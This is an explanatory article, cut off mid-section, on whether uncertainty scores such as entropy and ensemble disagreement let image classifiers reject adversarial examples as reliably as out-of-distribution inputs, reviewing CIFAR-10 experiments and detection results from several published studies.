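# Does Uncertainty-Based Rejection Detect Adversarial Examples as Well as Out-of-Distribution Inputs?

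## How does a classifier reject an input, and what are the two kinds it should reject?

An image classifier assigns each picture it receives to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose internal numbers (weights) are adjusted by training on many labelled pictures. For any input, such a network outputs a probability for every category, and the probabilities add up to 1, so it produces an answer even when no category on the list is right. One remedy is uncertainty-based rejection, in which the system computes a score for how uncertain the prediction is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer or passes the picture to a person.

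A rejection rule is useful for two kinds of input. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source unlike the training data. An adversarial example is an ordinary input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Research on the two developed largely separately. Lust and Condurache (2020) observed in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* that researchers usually tested detection methods only on the kind of input they were designed for, although both kinds lead the network to make predictions outside the region where it is reliable. Separate tests cannot show whether a rule that detects OOD inputs also detects adversarial examples.

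### Unfamiliar inputs

These experiments often use a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, including airplane, bird, dog and truck. Photographs of house numbers or apples are OOD for this classifier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, formally defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. The definition is applied to pairs of image and label, so a car is OOD for a classifier of animals because the pair "this image, car" never occurs in the animal data, even if the photograph looks ordinary.

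The benchmark splits OOD inputs by difficulty. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also consist of photographs of specific objects, but different ones. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that near-OOD inputs differ from the training data only in their categories, while far-OOD inputs also look considerably different, which makes them easier to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 pictures from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenery set because they overlapped with CIFAR's categories, and a detector would have been penalized for correctly accepting them.

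The classifier can only choose among its ten categories, and no OOD input, near or far, belongs to any of them, so rejection is the only good outcome. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) notes that a classifier cannot correctly label an input from an unseen class.

Corruption such as blur, noise, fog or heavy compression can make a photograph of a dog look quite unlike the training photographs, but Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, tested a rejection rule on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They could measure accuracy on these images because the corruption doesn't change the labels, but on house numbers and CIFAR-100 they could measure only how often the system accepted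 or rejected inputs.

### Altered inputs

Calling a change "slight" requires a measure of its size and a limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from some natural input x is at most ε. This limit, called the perturbation budget, is assumed to be small enough that changes within it don't affect the true category, so an altered image of a dog still shows a dog.

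Experimenters usually measure the distance with one of two norms. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) attacked fourteen CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so no pixel value could change by more than two, four or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Under the ℓ2 norm, the budget caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Jung and Lau's stronger attack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.7.

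The two figures are on different scales. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than twice the 0.7. An ℓ2 length of 0.7 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 3/255. A rejection rate under attack therefore means little without knowing the attack's budget and norm.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong category, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the category the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these goals as C(x′) ≠ y and C(x′) = y\*, where C is the classifier, y the true label and y\* the target.

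Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) distinguishes four levels, from white-box (full access to the model and its defences) through grey-box and black-box to no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders should assume the white-box case, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when its design is public.

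Whether an attacker knows the classifier is separate from whether the attack accounts for the rejection rule. A non-adaptive attack is designed only to cause an error, while an adaptive attack is also designed to keep the uncertainty score low enough to pass the rejection rule. The main attack by Kalita and Singh used gradients computed from the networks' weights but ignored the detection scores, so it was white-box toward the classifier and non-adaptive toward the detector.

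The simplest attack takes one step. Training a network means changing its weights so as to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, held the weights fixed and changed the image so as to raise the loss. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

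Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A linear example shows why such a small change can have a large effect. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum w·x of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The effect grows with the number of pixel values, even though none of them changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR image and a budget of 8/255, the sum shifts by about 96m. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of the images altered by FGSM and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Uncertainty scores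 have trouble detecting such confident errors.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point and steps again. If a step leaves S, the set of allowed perturbations, the projection Π moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times. Kalita and Singh used ten steps of size ε/4, which could together cover two and a half times the budget, so the projection was needed to keep the image within it. Mądry and colleagues found that restarts from many random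 points ended at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Jung and Lau used Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. A targeted attack instead steps down the loss for the target category. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the one-step version as a single step of gradient descent.

An attacker can perturb an OOD input in the same way, for example by altering a picture of a house number until the CIFAR-10 classifier accepts it as a truck. Such a perturbed OOD input has no correct label before or after the change.

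| Input | Example for a CIFAR-10 classifier | Does a correct label exist? | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far OOD | House number | No | Rejection |
| Near OOD | Apple | No | Rejection |
| Corrupted | Blurred dog | Yes: dog | "Dog", or rejection |
| Adversarial example | Dog with a small, chosen change | Yes: dog | Rejection, unless a better classifier can answer "dog" |
| Perturbed OOD | House number altered to pass as a truck | No | Rejection |

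An adversarial example is like the blurred dog in that one of the ten categories is its correct label. A better classifier could get it right, and much research on defences aims to build one. The house number belongs to none of the ten categories, so no classifier limited to them could label it correctly.

### The rule and its threshold

A rejection rule has two parts, a score s(x) that rises with uncertainty and a threshold τ:

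$$\text{output } f(x) \text{ if } s(x) \le \tau, \quad \text{otherwise reject}$$

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys the many variants of this scheme, which computer scientists have studied since Chow's work on optimal rejection around 1970. Some systems abstain, while others defer to a second model or to a human expert, in which case the designer must also account for the expert's time and mistakes. The paper also separates two reasons for rejecting an input. Ambiguity rejection concerns inputs close to the boundary between two categories, where even a well-trained model's prediction is a guess. Novelty rejection, or OOD detection, concerns inputs far from anything in the training data. Adversarial examples don't fit neatly into either category, since the attacker may leave the image close to its original and still push it well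 past the boundary.

The usual way to set τ is to choose what share of ordinary inputs the system should accept, then calculate the threshold from data not used in training. To accept 90%, one computes the score for every held-out image and sets τ to the 90th percentile. Jung and Lau did this for a committee of eight networks trained on CIFAR-10 and got a threshold of 0.183 on their scale. The committee then accepted 89.69% of fresh test images, very close to the target. This procedure fits the threshold only to ordinary images, so it is not tuned to reject unfamiliar or altered ones.

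### Three uncertainty scores

The uncertainty score that takes the least computation needs only one pass through one network. It is 1 minus the top softmax probability, which is the highest probability the network assigns to any category. Softmax is the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. If the top probability is 0.98, the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02.

Predictive entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

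$$H(p) = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$$

Entropy is zero when one category has probability 1 and highest when all categories are equally probable. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and its maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for two categories and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten.

The disagreement score needs several predictions for the same picture. Let p₁, …, p_K be the predictions and p̄ their average. Then

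$$J(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate ones. The literature also knows this quantity as mutual information or Jensen-Shannon disagreement. It is zero when all the predictions coincide, and for a single ordinary network it is always zero.

The several predictions have three common sources. An ensemble consists of separately trained networks, which may differ in their random starting weights, design or training data. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. If the switching continues at prediction time, each pass over the same picture gives a slightly different output, and a few dozen passes are used in place of a few dozen networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution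 over its weights instead of fixed values, and each draw from that distribution is a complete network.

Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a neural network. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reference method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, is practical only for models with up to a few hundred thousand weights. For larger models, researchers use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the true one. Monte Carlo dropout is a crude case of variational inference. All three sources produce a list of probability vectors, so the formulas above apply to each without change.

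Rearranging the last formula shows that predictive entropy, the total uncertainty, is the sum of the members' average entropy and their disagreement. Feng and colleagues, like much of the Bayesian literature, interpret the average entropy as uncertainty in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, which more training would not remove. They interpret the disagreement as uncertainty about the model, which arises where training data are scarce and differently trained networks extrapolate differently. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) preferred disagreement for detecting attacks because they supposed that adversarial examples lie away from natural images.

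A small calculation shows how the scores differ. In this example, an ensemble of five members classifies a picture of a cat as either cat or dog.

| Members' probabilities (cat / dog) | Average | Predictive entropy (nats) | Disagreement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three output 0.95 / 0.05, two output 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| All five output 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
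| All five output 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 |

When the committee's five members split three to two on a picture, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.68. Each member is quite confident, with an entropy of only 0.20, and the remaining 0.48 is disagreement. When all five give even odds on a picture, the entropy is almost the same, but the disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical. A rule based on entropy rejects both pictures, while a rule based on disagreement rejects only the first.

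If all five members wrongly give "dog" a probability of 0.98, every score is low. Disagreement is exactly zero, so no threshold on it can reject this picture without rejecting everything. Entropy is 0.10, and a threshold low enough to reject the picture would be too strict to use, because it would also reject every correct answer that the ensemble gives with a probability of 0.98 or less. Combining the scores doesn't help either. As Smith and Gal point out, disagreement can never exceed predictive entropy, so a confident average guarantees low disagreement. How well the disagreement score detects an attack depends on whether the attack splits the members or moves them all the same way.

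Scores from different works may be in different units. Jung and Lau use base-10 logarithms, so the maximum score for ten categories is 1. Multiplying their scores by 2.30 converts them to nats, which makes their threshold of 0.183 equal to 0.42 nats. The three-to-two split, at 0.48 nats, would just exceed that threshold.

### Measuring success

The rejection rate is the share of inputs that the rule rejects, and coverage is the share that it accepts. On ordinary, unaltered inputs, the rejection rate is called the false rejection rate because rejecting these inputs is usually undesirable, though not when the classifier would have misclassified them. A high rejection rate on house numbers is useful only with a low false rejection rate at the same threshold, since a rule that rejects every input would also reject all the house numbers.

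Selective accuracy is the accuracy on only the inputs a classifier accepts. In an example from Jung and Lau, a rule accepts 7,600 of 10,000 held-out images, and the classifier gets 380 of those wrong, so coverage is 76% and selective accuracy is 95%. They use the sample size to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true selective accuracy is at least 92.9%. This guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. OOD inputs by definition do not, and an attacker has strong reason to use inputs that do not.

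Selective accuracy, the accuracy on accepted inputs, can stay high while accuracy on all inputs falls, as long as the rule rejects the inputs the classifier would get wrong. On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, an enlarged committee of sixteen networks classified 69.70% of all images correctly. It accepted only 32.06% of the images and classified 93.64% of those correctly. Selective accuracy also applies to adversarial examples, which have true labels, but it is meaningless for OOD inputs because accepting any of them is an error.

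The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) dispenses with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen input of the kind to be caught scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{catch}} > s_{\text{ordinary}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{catch}} = s_{\text{ordinary}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means the score separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. Kalita and Singh found an AUROC of 0.37 when they used the top softmax probability to separate ordinary CIFAR-10 images from images altered by PGD at the smallest budget, 2/255. The network was more confident about the altered image in roughly 63 of 100 random pairs of one ordinary and one altered image.

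AUROC averages over all thresholds, so two scores with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold in use. If 80% of the OOD inputs score above every ordinary input and the other 20% score below every ordinary input, the AUROC is 0.80, and at a false rejection rate of 5% the rule catches 80% of the OOD inputs. If instead every OOD input scores just above the lowest 80% of ordinary inputs, the AUROC is still 0.80, but at the same false rejection rate the rule catches none. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of ordinary inputs that the system wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs.

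Rejection rates have the opposite weakness, since they depend on the threshold. Jung and Lau attacked their eight-network committee with untargeted Auto-PGD. The committee rejected about 34% of the attacked images at 0.183, the threshold fitted to ordinary images, and about 52% at 0.1008, a stricter threshold from another part of their study. Comparing the 52% with a rejection rate for house numbers at 0.183 would not show which inputs the committee rejects more readily, because the thresholds differ. Both figures also cover every attacked image, including the 13% or so that the committee still classified correctly, so they are not rejection rates for successful attacks alone.

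Two systems must be compared at the same false rejection rate, meaning the share of ordinary inputs they reject, because the same threshold can produce different rates. At a threshold of 0.183, the committee of eight rejected 10.3% of ordinary test images, while the enlarged committee of sixteen, whose members were more varied and disagreed more often, rejected 12.4%. When one system is tested on two kinds of input, the threshold must be the same for both.

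## Why was uncertainty expected to catch both?

The argument that a single ability could detect both starts from how few possible images look natural. A CIFAR image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static. Many researchers picture natural images as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all such lists. OOD inputs lie away from the part of the space that the training images cover. If adversarial examples do too, a score that rises with distance from the training data should be high for both, and one threshold could reject both.

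Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, inferred that an attack must push an image off the surface. Moving along the surface can change what the image shows, but an attack changes only the classifier's answer, and a person still sees a dog. Smith and Gal built on the same hypothesis and added that when an image is off the surface, the classifier extrapolates without constraint.

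Distance from the surface is hard to measure directly. Smith and Gal pointed out that pixel-by-pixel distance poorly reflects how similar two images look, and that models of the probability of whole images are difficult to scale. Uncertainty was a possible substitute for that distance. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. With a common choice of similarity function, the variance of its prediction is low near the training data and higher elsewhere. In theory, a Bayesian neural network should also be uncertain far from its training data.

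This approach is also attractive because the score itself needs no examples of attacks. A detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones, but measuring distance from the data requires no assumptions about how the attacker works.

The argument assumes that adversarial examples lie outside the data region and that the model is uncertain there. Most early experiments tested both assumptions together by checking whether uncertainty rose under attack.

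### Disagreement or entropy?

Smith and Gal argue that the disagreement score should cause fewer false alarms than entropy. A rule based on entropy would also reject natural images that are ambiguous, like the smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, but disagreement should stay low for such images.

They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by blending pairs of digits from different categories in two ways. The first method averaged the pixels, which gives a double exposure that resembles no handwritten digit. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Averaging the numbers for two digits and reconstructing an image from the result gives something closer to a plausible but ambiguous digit. Over 3,000 blends, disagreement rose for the double exposures and stayed roughly constant for the plausible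 digits, so it could separate the two kinds, while entropy could not.

Smith and Gal also explained why a simpler score, the variance of the predicted probabilities across dropout passes, had worked for Feinman and colleagues. Expanding the logarithms in the disagreement score as a series gives a leading term proportional to this variance, so the variance score is a rough version of the disagreement score.

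Their main test on realistic images used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, replaced its final layer and trained only the replacement, with dropout. They computed each score from 20 passes through the network, and tested whether it could separate attacked photographs from a mixture of ordinary ones and ones with random noise added. The attacks, all non-adaptive, were FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step much as PGD does, and BIM with momentum.

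| Attack and ℓ∞ budget | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of disagreement | Attacks that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5/255 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| BIM with momentum, 5/255 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| BIM, 10/255 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| BIM with momentum, 10/255 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |

Entropy failed as a detector. Its AUROC was 0.07, so the network was almost always more certain about the attacked photograph, and a rule that rejected the most certain predictions would have scored 0.93. Disagreement did modestly better than guessing against the iterative attacks, with an AUROC of 0.73. Against FGSM it did no better than guessing once Smith and Gal left out the attacks that had failed to change the label. They did not present dropout as a convincing defence. They thought it underestimated the uncertainty and that better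 approximations would make models harder to fool.

### Other early results

Feinman and colleagues combined the dropout variance over 50 passes with a density estimate, which measures how closely training images of the predicted category surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, and included noisy images among the ordinary ones. Across all attacks, the combined detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on house numbers and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. Neither score uses examples of attacks, but Feinman and colleagues used attacked training images to fit the rule that weights the two scores. Carlini and Wagner broke the detector later the same year.

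Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, used FGSM to attack four kinds of Bayesian network trained on MNIST, computing the gradient from the average of 100 sampled predictions. Three scores, including entropy and disagreement, rose with the strength of the attack. Random noise had a very similar effect, and they concluded that the networks might be treating adversarial images as lying away from the training data.

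This gave some support to the single-ability view, but the evidence was narrow. Rawat and colleagues plotted the uncertainty but reported no detection rates. In their closest comparison with noise, the adversarial images had a budget of 0.5, meaning each pixel could change by up to half the range from black to white. That is far more than the slight change that makes adversarial examples a distinct problem. They also used only one attack, the one-step FGSM.

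Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, used Gaussian processes, which are built so that uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. They expected adversarial examples to lie further from that data than ordinary inputs and so to have a higher variance. Their rule rejected any input whose variance or average output fell outside the range covering 95% of ordinary inputs. The table gives the percentage of inputs rejected when the attacker designed the changes against an ordinary neural network and then applied them to the Gaussian process. The last column is for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for a change with a small ℓ2 length.

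| Task | Unaltered inputs | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or legitimate email | 8.11 | 5.94 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Digit 1 or 9 | 8.86 | 3.68 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Digit 3 or 8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Malicious or harmless file | 10.95 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

The rule caught large changes to emails and to the digits 1 and 9. At ε = 0.1, it rejected altered inputs less often than unaltered ones in every task. Some of these low rates are harmless because the Gaussian process still classified at least 95% of the altered files correctly, leaving few errors to catch. The rule failed more clearly on the digits 3 and 8. At ε = 0.4, the process misclassified about half of the altered images and the rule rejected none.

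The ℓ2 attack also made the Gaussian process misclassify about 28% of the emails and 46% of the 3s and 8s, and the rule rejected no inputs in either case. Grosse and colleagues suggested that this happened because the model's similarity function is based on ℓ2 distance. An attack that keeps this distance small barely moves the input as the model measures it, so a score that reflects the distance changes little.

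### One distance for both kinds

Lee et al. (2018) made the most direct attempt at a single detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They knew of no earlier detector that worked well on both kinds of input. Because softmax probabilities can be high even for an abnormal input if it lies far from the boundary between categories, they used a score that measures distance in the network's internal feature space.

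Let f(x) be the values in the network's last hidden layer for input x. For each category c, they computed the average μ_c of these values over the training images, and they computed one matrix Σ that describes how the values vary around the averages. The score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

M(x) is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category average. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. A low M(x) marks the input as abnormal.

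Lee and colleagues improved the score with two additions. Before computing it, they nudged the input slightly in the direction that raises M. This step is like FGSM with a different aim, and it tends to separate ordinary inputs from OOD ones. They also computed the score at several layers and took a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation data.

At a false rejection rate of 5%, the full method caught 96.4% of house-number images shown to a CIFAR-10 network. The top softmax probability caught 32.5%, and the Mahalanobis score without the additions caught 54.5%. At the same false rejection rate, the full method caught 95.8% of adversarial examples made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier detector. A version tuned only on FGSM also detected three more complex attacks. These are the strongest early results suggesting that a single ability can catch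 both kinds of input, although all four attacks were non-adaptive.

The results of Lee and colleagues support the premise that both kinds of input produce unusual hidden values in the network, but they do not show that the classifier's predictions are also uncertain. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of their score that ignores the categories and measures only how unusual the hidden values are overall. This version detected both OOD inputs and adversarial examples about as well as the original, so the paper concluded that the score does not depend on classification confidence.

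### A recent version of the argument

Researchers still expect this. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) write in *AEGIS* that adversarial and OOD inputs often lie outside the learned training distribution, which should lower the evidence for any category and raise the uncertainty. Their detector, AEGIS, has three stages. First, a network trained on five types of attack makes a preliminary judgement about the image. The system then makes ten copies of the image with harmless changes, such as a flip or a blur, and measures how much the classifier's predictions and hidden values vary across the copies. A final network uses these measurements to decide whether the image is clean or was altered by one of the five types of attack.

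The final network outputs an amount of evidence for each of the six possibilities, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{K + \text{total evidence}}, \qquad K = 6$$

The uncertainty u is 1 with no evidence and 0.1 with total evidence of 54. Unlike an ensemble, this method needs only one network to estimate uncertainty about the model.

On Tiny ImageNet, AEGIS reached an AUROC of 0.96 against FGSM and 0.94 against PGD. Among attacks absent from its training, it scored 0.865 against PGD combined with rotation and scaling, and between 0.84 and 0.86 against several others. Replacing the evidence-based stage with an ordinary softmax lowered the overall AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86, so the uncertainty estimate contributed to detection.

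Boughdiri and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the classifier but did not test adaptive attacks, which would also try to keep AEGIS's scores low. They list such attacks among the remaining risks. They also did not test ordinary OOD images, such as photographs of unseen categories. Their results are therefore evidence that a detector can recognize a range of non-adaptive attacks, but the claim that the same uncertainty covers OOD inputs remains an expectation.

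### Do adversarial examples leave the data region?

Feinman and colleagues stated this premise as an assumption, but their measurements allow a partial test. For each attacked CIFAR-10 image, they checked whether the density estimate was lower than for the original image and whether the dropout uncertainty was higher. They ran two versions of BIM, one that stopped as soon as the network made an error and one that continued well past that point.

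| Attack | Density fell | Uncertainty rose | AUROC of combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.1% | 74.7% | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopped at the first error | 76.4% | 83.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM, continued | 98.8% | 4.0% | 0.95 |
| Saliency-map attack (changes few pixels) | 91.5% | 93.5% | 0.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.4% | 92.9% | 0.92 |

The density usually fell, and usually to below that of an image with the same amount of random noise. This supports the premise, although the density did not fall for about 30% of the FGSM images. The densities were also measured in the hidden layer of the attacked network, and an image can lie in a sparse region there without being an unusual picture.

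Only one of the two premises held for the continued version of BIM. Almost all of its images moved to sparser regions of the network's representation space, away from the data, but uncertainty rose for only 4% of them. The combined detector caught them because it also used the density score. A rule based on uncertainty alone would have tended to accept them over ordinary images.

Smith and Gal found similar gaps without an attack. They mapped the uncertainty of an MNIST network by decoding an image from each point in an autoencoder's two-dimensional latent space. The map had "holes" where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense, including a meaningless shape it classified as a 2. They suspected that dropout explores only weights close to a single solution, and that attacks exploit the holes this leaves. Pooling the predictions of a few separately trained dropout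 networks reduced the holes. Rawat and colleagues found that one of their four Bayesian networks was highly confident about random noise with the same pixel statistics as MNIST. Uncertainty can therefore fail to flag inputs far from the training data, whether they are unfamiliar or altered.

Even if uncertainty tracked distance perfectly, some adversarial examples might be too close to the data to detect. Feinman and colleagues distinguished three positions for an example that has left the surface:

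- It may be far from the images of the wrong category, where a density estimate can detect it.
- It may be close to those images and also close to the boundary between the categories, where the prediction should be uncertain.
- It may be close to those images but far from the boundary, in a "pocket" that the classifier has wrongly assigned. Both scores then have difficulty.

An adversarial example also need not leave the surface. An image can move along the surface and still show the same thing, as when a dog turns its head, but the inference that an attack must leave the surface assumes otherwise. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 17.4% of ordinary test images, all of which are natural images. If an attacker can get from a correctly classified photograph to one of these errors through small, natural-looking changes, the result is an adversarial example on the surface,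 and a detector that perfectly measured distance from the surface would accept it.

The attacks on AEGIS include two types designed to keep the image plausible. Geometric attacks rotate, shift or warp the image, and functional attacks change properties such as an object's texture. Neither type is limited to small changes in each pixel value, so both fall outside the usual perturbation budget. AEGIS detected them least well, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89 compared with 0.96 for FGSM. Boughdiri and colleagues attribute this to how much of the original image's structure the attacks preserve. The results are indirect evidence that detection gets harder as attacks stay closer to natural images, but nobody checked that the attacked images were natural.

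### The cats-and-dogs result, re-examined

Feng and colleagues examined the published code for Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment and found three errors.

One problem concerned batch normalization, a network component that rescales values using averages. It should take these averages from the current batch of images during training and use fixed ones at test time. The code left it in training mode and processed the clean, noisy and attacked photographs separately. Each photograph's score could therefore depend on the others in its group, and the detector may have used the resulting differences in scores to tell the groups apart.

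Another error was that the code cut off the noisy photographs' pixel values at 0 and 1, although their scale runs to 255. This removed most of the information and left the noisy photographs looking much alike, with very little disagreement about any of them. Because they counted as ordinary images, their low scores raised the AUROC. If noisy photographs made up half of the ordinary group and all scored below every attacked photograph, a score no better than chance at separating clean from attacked photographs would still have an AUROC of 0.75, slightly above the best figure that Smith and Gal reported.

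The remaining error weakened the attack by making it follow the gradient of a distorted loss. The network already output probabilities, but the attack software was written for raw outputs and applied softmax again. With two categories, a second softmax turns probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 into about 0.72 and 0.28, and even complete certainty becomes only 0.73.

After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with ten-step PGD at a budget of 10/255. They measured accuracy on the accepted photographs as the rule rejected more photographs. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, whereas it would have risen if the rule had been removing attacked photographs. Detection was therefore no better than random, and disagreement did no better than entropy. With 40 steps, the rule rejected more clean photographs than attacked ones. Neither version of PGD used the uncertainty score.

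The errors were in the cats-and-dogs code, so they do not affect the experiment with blended digits. That experiment still supports using disagreement rather than entropy to tell unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, but none of the blended digits was an adversarial example.

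## How do rejection rates compare when one system faces both?

Jung and Lau made the most direct comparison. They tested their enlarged committee of sixteen CIFAR-10 networks on both kinds of input, using the same threshold for each: the committee rejected any input with a disagreement score above 0.1008. It rejected 86.3% of CIFAR-100 photographs and 90.3% of house numbers. When they attacked the committee with an ℓ2 budget of 0.7, it rejected 60.5% of the images from an untargeted attack and about 30% of those from a targeted attack.

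These figures are averages over five separately trained committees. The rates under attack varied more between committees (standard deviations of 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points) than the OOD rates did (about 1 point), but the gaps between the attack and OOD rates are much larger than this variation. The attack was Auto-PGD with ten steps and four restarts, and it followed the gradient of the committee's averaged prediction. Although the attack was non-adaptive, the attacked images passed the rule roughly three to seven times as often as the OOD inputs.

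### Counting only the errors

The rejection rates for attacks include images that the committee would still classify correctly, and accepting those does no harm. The share of wrong answers that the rule catches is a fairer basis for comparison. If c is the coverage, a the selective accuracy and A the accuracy on all inputs, then

$$\text{share of errors rejected} = 1 - \frac{c\,(1-a)}{1-A}$$

For the targeted attack, c is 0.70, a is 0.256 and A is 0.180, so the rule rejected 37% of the errors. The table applies the formula to Jung and Lau's other averages, all at a threshold of 0.1008. The results are approximate because they combine averages over five trials.

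| Input to the committee of sixteen | Rejected | Wrong answers, if it always had to answer | Share of wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 90.3% | 100% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.3% | 100% | 86% |
| Most severe corruptions | 67.9% | 30.3% | 93% |
| Attack made on another network | 60.1% | 12.7% | 93% |
| Untargeted attack on the committee | 60.5% | 83.7% | 70% |
| Targeted attack on the committee | 30% | 82.0% | 37% |

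The committee rejected about 60% of the images from the untargeted attack on it and about 60% of those made by attacking another network. It would have classified most of the images from the other network correctly, and the rejection rule caught nearly all the errors. The untargeted attack on the committee caused far more errors, and the rule missed 30% of them.

Counting only errors narrows the gap between OOD inputs and untargeted attacks from about 26–30 points to 16–20. The gap for targeted attacks remains about 50 points.

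### How attacks shaped the committee and its threshold

Jung and Lau had already used attacks to build this system. Eight of its sixteen members are ordinary VGG and ResNet networks. The other eight are specialists trained on images altered by a weaker attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and two steps.

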